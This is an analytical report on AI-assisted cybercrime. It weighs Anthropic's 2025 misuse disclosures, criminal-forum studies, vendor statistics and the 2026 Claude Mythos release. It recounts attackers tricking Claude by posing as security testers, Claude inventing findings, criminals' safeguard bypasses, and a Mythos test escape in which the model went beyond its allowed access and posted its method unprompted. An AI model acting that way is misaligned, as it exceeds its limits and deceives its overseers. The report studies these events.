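Anthropic had much better evidence than the MIT paper, because it could read the criminal's requests to Claude and Claude's responses, but it published very little of that evidence. It named no victims in its report and marked the transcripts and ransom notes there as "simulated", meaning that they were reconstructions. It shared technical indicators, the traces that help others recognise the same attacker, only with "key partners". The AI Incident Database includes Anthropic's own page among the reports on the incident, so some of the apparent support for Anthropic's account comes from Anthropic itself.

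The report also did not measure how much AI helped the attacker. Anthropic concluded that one person using AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. That may be right, but gangs were stealing data and threatening to publish it long before Claude existed, and Anthropic did not estimate how many organisations a skilled criminal could have attacked in a month without Claude. The report therefore supports its claim that a crime took place much better than its claim about how much AI added.

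Anthropic closed the accounts and began building a filter to detect similar activity. A working filter would be useful whether or not the case was unprecedented, as long as it does not block too many legitimate security testers, who make similar requests.

### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had got into "a handful". It detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

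The most widely quoted figure was that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not say what it was a percentage of. The figure does not quite match a share of time. In one of the report's examples, the human operators spent two to ten minutes for every one to four hours of Claude's activity, or roughly 1% to 14% of the total time, while Anthropic put their share of the effort at 10% to 20%.

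The figure also covered only "tactical" work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic dropped the qualification and said that AI had performed 80% to 90% "of the campaign", although performing most of the tactical steps is different from running most of the campaign.

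Anthropic corrected the announcement the next day, changing its claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Journalists made errors too. CyberScoop opened an otherwise sceptical article by saying the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about 30 and breached a few.

Even by Anthropic's account, the hackers had to check all of Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. The attack was therefore not the fully automated kind that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had called unlikely before 2027.

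### What outsiders could not check

Beaumont complained that the November report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the computers from which an attack came. Without such indicators, Anthropic's account is hard to test. He also said that the methods it described were standard and that existing defences could already detect them. This second complaint is mainly about the importance of Anthropic's account rather than its accuracy.

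*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article carried by the University of Melbourne, explains that a company that finds the indicators (traces) of a known attack in its own records can infer that the same hackers attacked it. Anthropic's report did not include indicators, so security teams could not use it to look for the intruders. A consultant quoted in The Stack described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign, so secrecy is not a general rule in such cases.

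heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes two critics who went further. Security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got the models to do what nobody else could. Both relied on their experience of what AI tools could do at the time. They had not seen Anthropic's records, so they could not rule out that a well-funded group had done better than they expected.

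Anthropic answered part of this in the report, saying that it had informed the authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. It acknowledged that the hackers had relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and argued that this made the case more worrying because others could copy it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that building the system behind the attack had taken a lot of human work.

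This reply answers the complaint about standard methods fairly well, because ordinary methods become more dangerous when each attacker can use them on many targets at once. But Anthropic gave no figure for how many targets the group could have handled without Claude, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI added. The reply is less satisfactory for organisations that did not hear from Anthropic and could not check whether they were victims.

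Anthropic also had reasons to want publicity. Semafor observed that such disclosures had strengthened its reputation as one of the more open AI companies without doing it obvious harm. In the report, Anthropic advised security teams to try using AI, which it sells, for defence. When the US senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation in response to the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that help write them. LeCun was not neutral either, since he worked for a competitor that gave its models away and stood to lose from strict rules.

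Anthropic admitted in its report that hackers had tricked Claude into helping them by posing as legitimate security testers, that the attack had gone on for some time before Anthropic detected it, and that Claude had made things up. A company inventing a story to promote its product would probably have left these details out, so it is unlikely that Anthropic invented the whole affair. The details do not, however, confirm the 80% to 90% estimate.

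Later disclosures support the general claim that criminals use AI agents for serious work more than the particular claim about what a Chinese group did in September 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A separate Anthropic analysis sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into the categories of a framework that security teams already use, which makes them easier to compare with other companies' findings. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own records. The case that Sophos reported in May 2026 is more independent, because Sophos found the AI agents in a customer's network and had no part in making the model. It shows that criminals have used agents for serious work, but it cannot confirm the claim about the Chinese group.

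### Why some claims held up better

| Claim | Was there a crime? | How the source knew that AI was involved | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan and Safe Security | Yes, thousands | It labelled whole gangs as AI users | The paper's tables and citations |
| PromptLock | No | ESET examined the program | Digital fingerprints of the files |
| Anthropic, August | Yes, on Anthropic's account | It had records of Claude's use | Almost nothing |
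| Anthropic, November | Yes, on Anthropic's account | It had records of Claude's use | Almost nothing |

Safe Security, ESET and Anthropic all had a motive to exaggerate, because they sell things that frightened customers might buy, yet ESET described PromptLock correctly from the start. The evidence available to each source is a better guide to whether its claims were sound than its motive. ESET had the program and Anthropic had the conversations, while Siegel and colleagues cited nothing that showed most of the gangs using AI.

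Public evidence made errors easier to correct, but only when someone checked it. ESET published the fingerprints of PromptLock's files, and the NYU researchers recognised their own work within days. The MIT paper's sources were just as public, but the figure circulated for months because the people repeating it did not check them. Anthropic's reports are harder to correct because they give outsiders no sources to check. The error about requests per second was an exception because the number was obviously implausible.

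Readers can therefore reject the 80.83% figure outright and treat PromptLock as a real demonstration that had no victims. Anthropic's two cases probably happened roughly as it described, though how much AI contributed is still uncertain. The November hackers used familiar tools that existing defences could detect, and the ransomware gangs mostly got in with stolen passwords or through old flaws, so stronger login checks and promptly patching flaws were worth paying for whatever AI's contribution.

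## What criminal forums show about AI use, 2022 to 2026

The claims about AI-run crime in 2025 came from companies and researchers observing criminals from the outside. Criminals also talk to each other on online forums, where they trade tools, ask for help and complain about being cheated. Sellers there exaggerate as much as any vendor, but buyers dispute their claims, and neither group benefits from alarming companies about AI. In the largest study of forum posts about AI, Hughes and colleagues found that until the end of 2025 AI had changed ordinary cybercrime far less than the news suggested.

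### Reading the forums

The researchers used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If a term appeared anywhere in a thread, meaning an opening post and its replies, they included the whole thread. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

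A topic model, software that groups texts with similar language, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Eleven concerned AI, and none exceeded 100 threads in any month. The peak of about 25 WormGPT threads at a time came from a separate keyword search. The topic counts are rough because the model failed to assign 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI to any topic. It also needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it was likely to miss a new criminal technique that only a few people were discussing.

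The researchers therefore relied more on reading. Two of them read about 3,200 threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They drew 300 of the 3,200 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics. They used a language model to select the rest, which seemed to be about "vibe coding" (having AI write a program from plain-language instructions) or hacking done the same way.

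Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, AI agents do the work of a gang, so one person can run a criminal business. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", chatbots bring in more beginners and save experienced criminals some time, but the trade stays much the same. They concluded that even the milder version might overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

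### What worked and what did not

Most cybercriminals never needed to write much code. They buy or copy ready-made scripts, website templates and stolen data, so few of them have much use for a chatbot that writes programs. Beginners who tried it often got broken programs they could not fix, and more experienced forum members mocked them. Skilled programmers saved time, but most of the successes they described came from their legitimate jobs and hobbies.

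Criminal chatbots did no better. Forum members speculated about how these chatbots might change hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that they had taught beginners anything useful. Many newcomers also join forums to learn from other hackers and be accepted by them, which a chatbot can't offer.

AI helped most with schemes that earn little per attempt and so depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, to run social media bots and to keep up romance frauds. They had automated much of this work long before ChatGPT. AI made the output more varied, which made it harder to catch with filters that look for repetition.

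Even these gains were often disappointing. Google's AI summaries reduced visits to spam sites as well as legitimate ones. Cheaper production had also led to oversupply, as it often does in legal trades. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead, and others advised charging more for conversations with a real woman because customers had come to expect a machine.

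### Wider use from January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads since November 2022, and read 575 of them. They found that forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January, at about the same time as the software industry.

Most of this was ordinary programming for illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from the tools, and people who had built programs with AI complained that nobody would buy them. Prices for freelance programming fell. Some members used AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and running bots. The researchers describe AI help with coding as a new baseline that gives nobody much of an advantage, because everyone has it.

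That is a reasonable account of competition between criminals, but it is less informative about their victims. If every fraudster can build a fake shop in half the time, none of them gains on the others, but the public may face twice as many fake shops. Hughes and colleagues studied conversations rather than counting crimes, so they could not test this.

### How sceptical coverage misled

Some coverage of the study was as careless as the stories it seemed to correct. In the study, 97.3% of the threads fell into a category called "other", and the news site Decrypt presented that figure as the study's conclusion.

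That figure came from the language model that picked threads for the researchers to read. Four of its five labels concerned vibe coding or hacking with AI, and the fifth was "other". A thread about AI-made pictures for romance fraud would therefore belong in "other", even though it concerns both crime and AI. So would many threads unrelated to AI, because a search for the word "model" also finds discussions of phone models.

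The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers checked the threads that the language model had placed in the four specific categories, about a fifth had nothing to do with AI, and almost all the rest were in the wrong category. The researchers used the labels only to find threads worth reading, not as statistics. The 97.3% figure therefore cannot show how many criminals use AI or how many find it useful.

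The University of Edinburgh announced the results under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which also overstated the evidence. The study had found AI well established in spam and bot farming. Its data ended in December 2025, and by the time the announcement appeared in May 2026, forum members had been taking up Claude for about four months.

Ben Collier, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Edinburgh that AI was "not delivering them real benefits in their own work". He told industry not to panic yet, but warned that companies adopting poorly secured AI systems were exposing themselves to "catastrophic new attacks". He may be right, but this is a forecast, like the vendor warnings he was answering, and the forums provide almost no support for it. The researchers found hardly any discussion of attacking companies' AI systems beyond news stories and a few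 remarks about badly built websites.

### Elite forums and a fraud marketplace of ideas

Two smaller studies cover some of what Hughes and colleagues may have missed. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) examined 163 threads from 21 forums, including invitation-only forums used by experienced criminals, between January and July 2025. They rated the technical level of 31.9% of the threads as high. If skilled criminals had secretly been far ahead of others, some sign of it might have appeared in these threads.

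They found much interest in AI but little settled use, and called this the "experimental curiosity stage". Forum members mostly discussed mainstream products. They also named 27 criminal AI tools in 50 threads, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT was still the most discussed of these, with 13 threads, almost two years after its maker closed it.

News coverage led some of these criminals to look for criminal chatbots. One user had seen reports everywhere about a new one but could not find it and wondered whether it existed. Another was looking for a different chatbot and was told that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. Coverage may have had the same effect with WormGPT in 2023, but these forum posts show the effect directly.

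The sample is small and was filtered several times. Paquette works for Flare, a security vendor. Flare's AI search tool produced 12,707 threads, and the researchers chose the 163 from these. They excluded discussions of sexual images, which they considered peripheral to their question, although such images are one of the best-documented harms of AI.

The study by Dupont and colleagues also attracted a misleading headline, this time an alarming one. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* suggested routine use, but the study had described experiments. The article itself was more careful and quoted Dupont's warning that "advertising does not mean adoption".

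Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They sorted the communities by stage of the crime, from building tools and obtaining stolen data to taking money from banks and laundering it. They searched 373,024 posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions and found at least one in 1,102 of them.

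Of those messages, 682 were in the hacking community and only eight were in the two communities devoted to carrying out bank fraud and laundering the proceeds. The low count is weaker evidence than it seems that AI had not reached the crimes themselves, because those two communities hold less than 5% of all the messages. If AI talk were spread evenly, they would have about 52 such messages. A fairer comparison leaves out the hackers, who talk about AI much more than anyone else. At the average rate of the other eight communities, the expected number is about 24.

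Eight is still well below 24, so the gap is probably real. But the split between preparing a fraud and carrying it out is less clear than Sundriyal and colleagues suggest. They count forging identity documents as one of the later, practical stages, but AI came up there about as often as in the communities that discuss fraud techniques.

A keyword search also finds only people who name the tool. Someone who has used a chatbot to write to a victim need not mention it when asking how to move the money. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, according to figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite. Some of those victims will have been wrong to think AI was involved. But with so many complaints, the scarcity of mentions in two communities on one forum can't mean that hardly anyone uses AI to commit fraud. Sundriyal and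 colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether AI is of little use at that stage, has not reached it yet, or is used there by people who don't mention it.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Main finding | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads up to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | Little help for beginners, then wide use for ordinary programming | Closed groups and private chats |
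| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads from 21 forums, January to July 2025 | Curiosity and experiments, including among skilled users | Sexual images, and anything after July 2025 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | 373,024 posts and comments on one forum, 2018 to January 2026 | AI talk concentrated among hackers | Users of AI who do not mention it |

### What the vendors counted

Security vendors watch many of the same forums, and in 2026 they published much more dramatic figures. In the most dramatic case, reported by Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, Flashpoint found that AI-related discussions on criminal forums rose 1,500% between November and December 2025, from about 362,000 mentions to more than six million.

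Within a day, some coverage was presenting this count of mentions as a rise in crime. Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* (2026) also carried the line "AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%". The AI-written summary of *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, described "a 1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime". If crime had multiplied sixteenfold in a month, banks and police would have noticed. A burst of automated posts or a change in the channels Flashpoint collected could raise a count of mentions that quickly.

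Another entry in the monitor, OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), attributes a nearly fivefold rise in ransomware victims to tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, based on a report by the vendor Fortinet. The forum studies and another vendor's report, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), make this very hard to believe. The Rapid7 report describes WormGPT as now mainly a brand name and the market as a whole as unstable and full of hype.

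Some vendor counts agree more closely with the academic work. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. CSO Online (2026) reported that posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. The rise began just when Hughes and colleagues saw forum members starting to use Claude. But many of these posts were advertisements, and Halcyon found that some sellers of "WormGPT" took the money and delivered nothing.

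The sources also disagree about 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) took its figure from the vendor KELA, while Hughes and colleagues found that talk of criminal chatbots declined from early that year. On one prominent Russian-language forum, Sophos found fewer than 150 posts about AI in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrencies. Both trends may be real, because KELA's figure includes Telegram, where many sellers advertise. Sellers may have been promoting the tools harder while forum members lost interest.

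An impressive post on a criminal forum can mean little. In its June 2026 review, Sophos reported that the administrator of one forum had described a new tool in almost the same words that someone else had used in a public post on X the day before. A vendor counting AI-related posts would have included this one, though the administrator may only have copied and pasted.

### What safeguards cost criminals

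Hughes and colleagues are generally hostile to AI companies, but they found the companies' safeguards useful. In 2023 forum members often bypassed them easily. After late 2024 members complained that bypasses that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By 2026 the bypasses had become more elaborate. Few of these safeguards would stop a determined expert, but a criminal who has to find a new bypass every week can't easily build a large automated business that depends on it.

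The alternatives have drawbacks too. Some criminals run freely available models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or watch what they do. Dupont and colleagues found forum members warning one another that such models were too slow and weak for serious work. Others worried that the companies behind mainstream chatbots would pass their conversations to the police, or that a criminal chatbot might be a trap or a way to steal their data.

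Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what forum sellers charge for material such as fake nude pictures, since prices should rise when safeguards improve. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar per picture. At that rate, the roughly three million sexualised images that Grok is estimated to have produced in 11 days would have cost its users about $3 million. Nobody seems to have tracked these prices over time yet, so the evidence that safeguards raise criminals' costs still rests mostly on complaints.

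Forum members buy stolen AI accounts partly because subscriptions are expensive, so these purchases don't necessarily show that safeguards are getting in their way. One advertisement offered an account for $80 that normally cost $250 a month. Safeguards also do little to stop criminals from using AI for ordinary programming, because a request for a script that sorts emails gives no grounds for refusal, whether it comes from a charity or a fraudster.

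The protection may also weaken as free models improve, because criminals will give up less by switching to them. According to the vendor ReliaQuest, many criminals now prefer a less capable model without restrictions because it is more predictable. In July 2026, researchers at ThreatDown, another vendor, found more than 6,000 openly published models whose makers described them as being without safeguards. The count relies on those descriptions, and many of the people who download such models are hobbyists.

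### Who does not post

Forums give the clearest view of low-level criminals who discuss their work openly. Government spies do not ask strangers there for advice, and established gangs can talk in private. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 reports, for example, would not have appeared in a study of open forums. Hughes and colleagues also found no detailed accounts of using deepfakes to defraud companies, and they suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud. The group that stole $25 million from Arup was presumably one of them.

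Even people who post have reasons to hold back. Dupont and colleagues point out that a criminal with a profitable method loses his advantage by sharing it. They add that some of the posts in their data may come from police officers or security analysts posing as criminals. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026), which covers the Sophos review, reports that the loudest enthusiasts and opponents lead the discussion while others experiment in silence.

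Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had given criminals a large advantage, a trade in it should have become visible by now, because criminals have usually sold their advantages as well as used them. When a technique works, some criminals package it, others offer customer support, and beginners ask for the guide. The researchers found no such trade in AI tools for running attacks or managing networks of hijacked computers.

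This reasoning works for tools that are hard to make, but less well for a product that anyone can get from the manufacturer. In the study, some members asked for bots that could browse shopping sites like a human, and others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. No market for the bots developed because those agents could already do much of the job, so the lack of trade was a sign that the ordinary product was good enough.

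The researchers also drew opposite conclusions from declines in discussion. They took fading talk about criminal chatbots as a sign that the tools were not much use, but suggested that talk about writing spam articles with AI faded because the method had started to work and no longer needed discussing. Both readings are plausible, and the researchers had read the threads, but a decline in discussion alone can't show whether a method works.

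In 2026, members of criminal forums began advertising and requesting skills in using AI, and Sophos saw more offers to hire AI specialists from January. This trade suggests that AI had become useful to more criminals, though so far mainly for general programming and fraud. Many of the offers were scams, including fake sales of access to Claude.

Dupont and colleagues suggest that police should exploit this distrust by flooding forums with fake AI products and planting stories about criminals who got caught using them. This could slow adoption with few resources. But it would also ruin the forums as evidence, because researchers could no longer tell a cheated customer from a police officer posing as one.

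### Do extinction scenarios distort regulation?

Hughes and colleagues also argue that scenarios in which AI escapes human control and seizes vital systems are "effectively science fiction" but strongly influence regulation. In their view, these stories are criti-hype that makes the technology look powerful, attracts investors and leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The researchers support the claim about regulation with a single citation and did not test it. Some evidence does support it: President Biden's 2023 order listed evasion of human control among the gravest risks, and the AI laboratories' first safety frameworks concentrated on catastrophes and left out ordinary fraud. This suggests that fear of catastrophe influenced regulation. To show that it distorted regulation, the researchers would have to identify rules against everyday harms that governments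 neglected because they were worrying about extinction.

There is little sign in the American record that warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. The binding rules of those years mostly dealt with everyday harms, such as cloned voices in phone calls, deceptive election advertising and fake sexual images. Biden's executive order lasted 15 months. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms. Extinction scenarios probably influenced laboratories' testing more than legislative bans.

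Some of what the researchers wrote about AI itself is also out of date. They saw "little indication" that current models were on a path towards breaking out of containment and reaching the wider internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the first step in the scenario, though the agents did not seize any vital system. The August version of the study cites OpenAI's notice about the incident but still contains the remark about science fiction.

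The researchers wrote that they had seen no credible account of AI finding new software flaws. That is still a fair description of the forums, but it is out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In April, Anthropic had announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged comparable to highly skilled human researchers at finding such flaws. The researchers also cite an experiment in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower, but it tested tools from early 2025, before the models that forum members adopted in January 2026.

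None of this undermines their findings about how ordinary cybercriminals behaved up to July 2026, but it limits how far anyone can project them forward. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals rarely invent technology and instead adapt what industry and governments have developed. If so, the forums will be among the last places a new capability appears, and a bank that waited to see it discussed there would have little time to repair its software.

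## Claude Mythos and the response of banks and regulators, spring and summer 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of America's biggest banks in Washington to warn them about the model. Anthropic had said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company had no plans to release it to the public. Over the next three months, regulators on four continents met their banks, Anthropic and its partners found thousands of software flaws, and the US government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newer models.

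### The announcement and the meetings

News of Claude Mythos first got out by accident on 26 March, when *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left draft blog posts about it in a public database. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model, and Axios reported that the company had been warning officials about what the model could do.

Anthropic made the formal announcement in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before anyone else had a comparable model.

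According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell arranged the bank meeting at short notice, though many executives were already in town for an industry gathering. They summoned the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank was already a Glasswing partner, could not attend.

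The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributed the meeting, held on the same day as the announcement, to talks that Anthropic had already been having with the government. Press coverage of the announcement is very unlikely to have prompted it. Anthropic warned officials, who then warned the banks, and the public learned of the warning afterwards.

The meeting itself then became news. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April, and officials in India, Japan and Australia held similar meetings. In Britain, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, 16 April, cited in Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).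 A regulator that held no meeting would have looked careless if an attack had followed, which is the reputational pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing; Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs |
| 13 April | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its first tests of the model |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports the first results of Glasswing |
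| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |

### What outsiders could check in April

Anthropic described three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. Developers had fixed them all before the announcement.

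For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document says, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can use the hash to check that the company had it in April.

This was good evidence that the model could find old, well-hidden flaws, but readers had to take it on trust that there were thousands of them. CSO Online reported that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked through public records that month and could attribute only one catalogued flaw to Glasswing.

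The first outside tests came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

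Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defences. Memex's *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) described these results as largely supporting Anthropic. The results do support Anthropic's general claim about hacking ability, but the institute had not checked the claim about flaws in every major operating system and browser.

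Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provided better evidence on that. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but it had little to gain from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own product.

Other results were less impressive. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview fully exploited flaws in Firefox's code in 72.4% of attempts, but in under 5% when testers removed the two easiest flaws. The older Opus 4.6 had originally found the flaws. Outside researchers tested eight freely available models on one of the flaws highlighted in the announcement, and all eight identified it. This evidence is weaker if the researchers showed the models the relevant code, because much of the difficulty is knowing where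 to look.

### Hype and counterhype

Much of the coverage went well beyond this evidence. In flyingpenguin's *America Prepares as Anthropic Mythos is 100X More Deadly*, the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer complained that NBC News had gathered vendors to warn of crashed financial systems, locked hospitals and disabled water plants. He said the film *WarGames* had produced the same article in 1983. He was right to question the sources, who were selling protection, but the weakness shown in *WarGames* was real.

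*Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* by Newport quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who interrupted his writing on the war with Iran to announce a "stunning advance" with "equally profound geopolitical implications". Analysts quoted by The Ringer (2026) disagreed sharply. The research firm Forrester called Anthropic "the most important partner for every cybersecurity company", while the AI critic Ed Zitron likened the affair to a poor imitation of *War of the Worlds*.

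A story about the model's "escape" was still circulating in the autumn. On 29 September an essay in the Spanish newspaper *El País* described a researcher eating a sandwich when an email arrived with the news that the AI had escaped from Anthropic's laboratory. *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?* (González Senosiain, 2026) compared this account with Anthropic's technical report. Testers had told an early version of the model to try to get out of a closed environment and send the researcher a message. It did both, and the researcher was indeed eating a sandwich when the email arrived. The model gained wider internet access than it should have had, but showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems. More worryingly, it also posted an account of its method on several obscure websites without being asked.

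Many security professionals were calmer. In *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by Insurance Journal, Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the broader response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. Evans also has a commercial interest, since Semgrep sells tools that look for flaws in code. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the vendor Halcyon, pointed out that ransomware gangs were already completing attacks in under an hour and that most threats still did not involve AI.

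The same Reuters analysis also covered Google's announcement on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Google called this the first such case. So five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the threat the company had warned about was no longer hypothetical, although Reuters did not connect the group to Mythos.

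Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a middle position, calling Mythos "a real but incremental step". Even if models from the previous year could have found the same flaws, models from five years earlier could not, and people tend to overlook large changes that happen in small steps. The British tests fit this view fairly well. Earlier models had made gains similar to the increase from 16 steps to 22, but this one was enough to complete the attack.

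### Danger as marketing

Some critics saw the withholding of Mythos as a marketing trick, like OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 on safety grounds in 2019. An AI company that calls its product too dangerous to release also invites criti-hype, which is criticism that accepts and amplifies exaggerated claims about a technology's power.

Anthropic gained from the episode. Reuters judged that the reaction had raised the company's stature at a time when the Pentagon was calling it a supply-chain risk. Governments and banks soon asked for access. The $100 million that Anthropic committed to Glasswing was in credits for its own model, and the company had already set the price participants would pay once the credits ran out.

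But a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its strongest model for nine weeks, and the British institute and Mozilla had confirmed part of what it said. Simon Willison, a software developer with no product to protect by agreeing with Anthropic, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Platformer raised the charge of marketing in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and asked outside experts about the announcement, partly because the writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic.

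Anthropic gave its own reasons in an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing*. It wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It kept most of the flaws secret because the industry customarily gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it.

Partners mostly praised Mythos, with some qualifications. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Reuters that it scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. He said users also needed substantial computing power and a carefully built setup, and compared a newcomer using it to a cyclist in a Formula One car. That would make Mythos less useful to an amateur criminal than the headlines implied. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street, however, expected the barrier to fall quickly.

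The 90-day custom is a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw, but a poor reason to leave the public record out of date. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had published a ledger of the flaws it reported but did not update it for more than three months. In June, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained of "something fishy about the data" and objected to a company that "just says 'trust us'".

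### Thousands of flaws and 97 repairs

Anthropic's May update gives the best figures on what the model achieved, at least for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The company had scanned more than 1,000 such projects. The middle column's totals for flaws reported and repaired come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May | All flaws | Rated high or critical |
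|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| People had checked | Not given | 1,752 |
| Anthropic had told the developers about | 1,596 | 530 |
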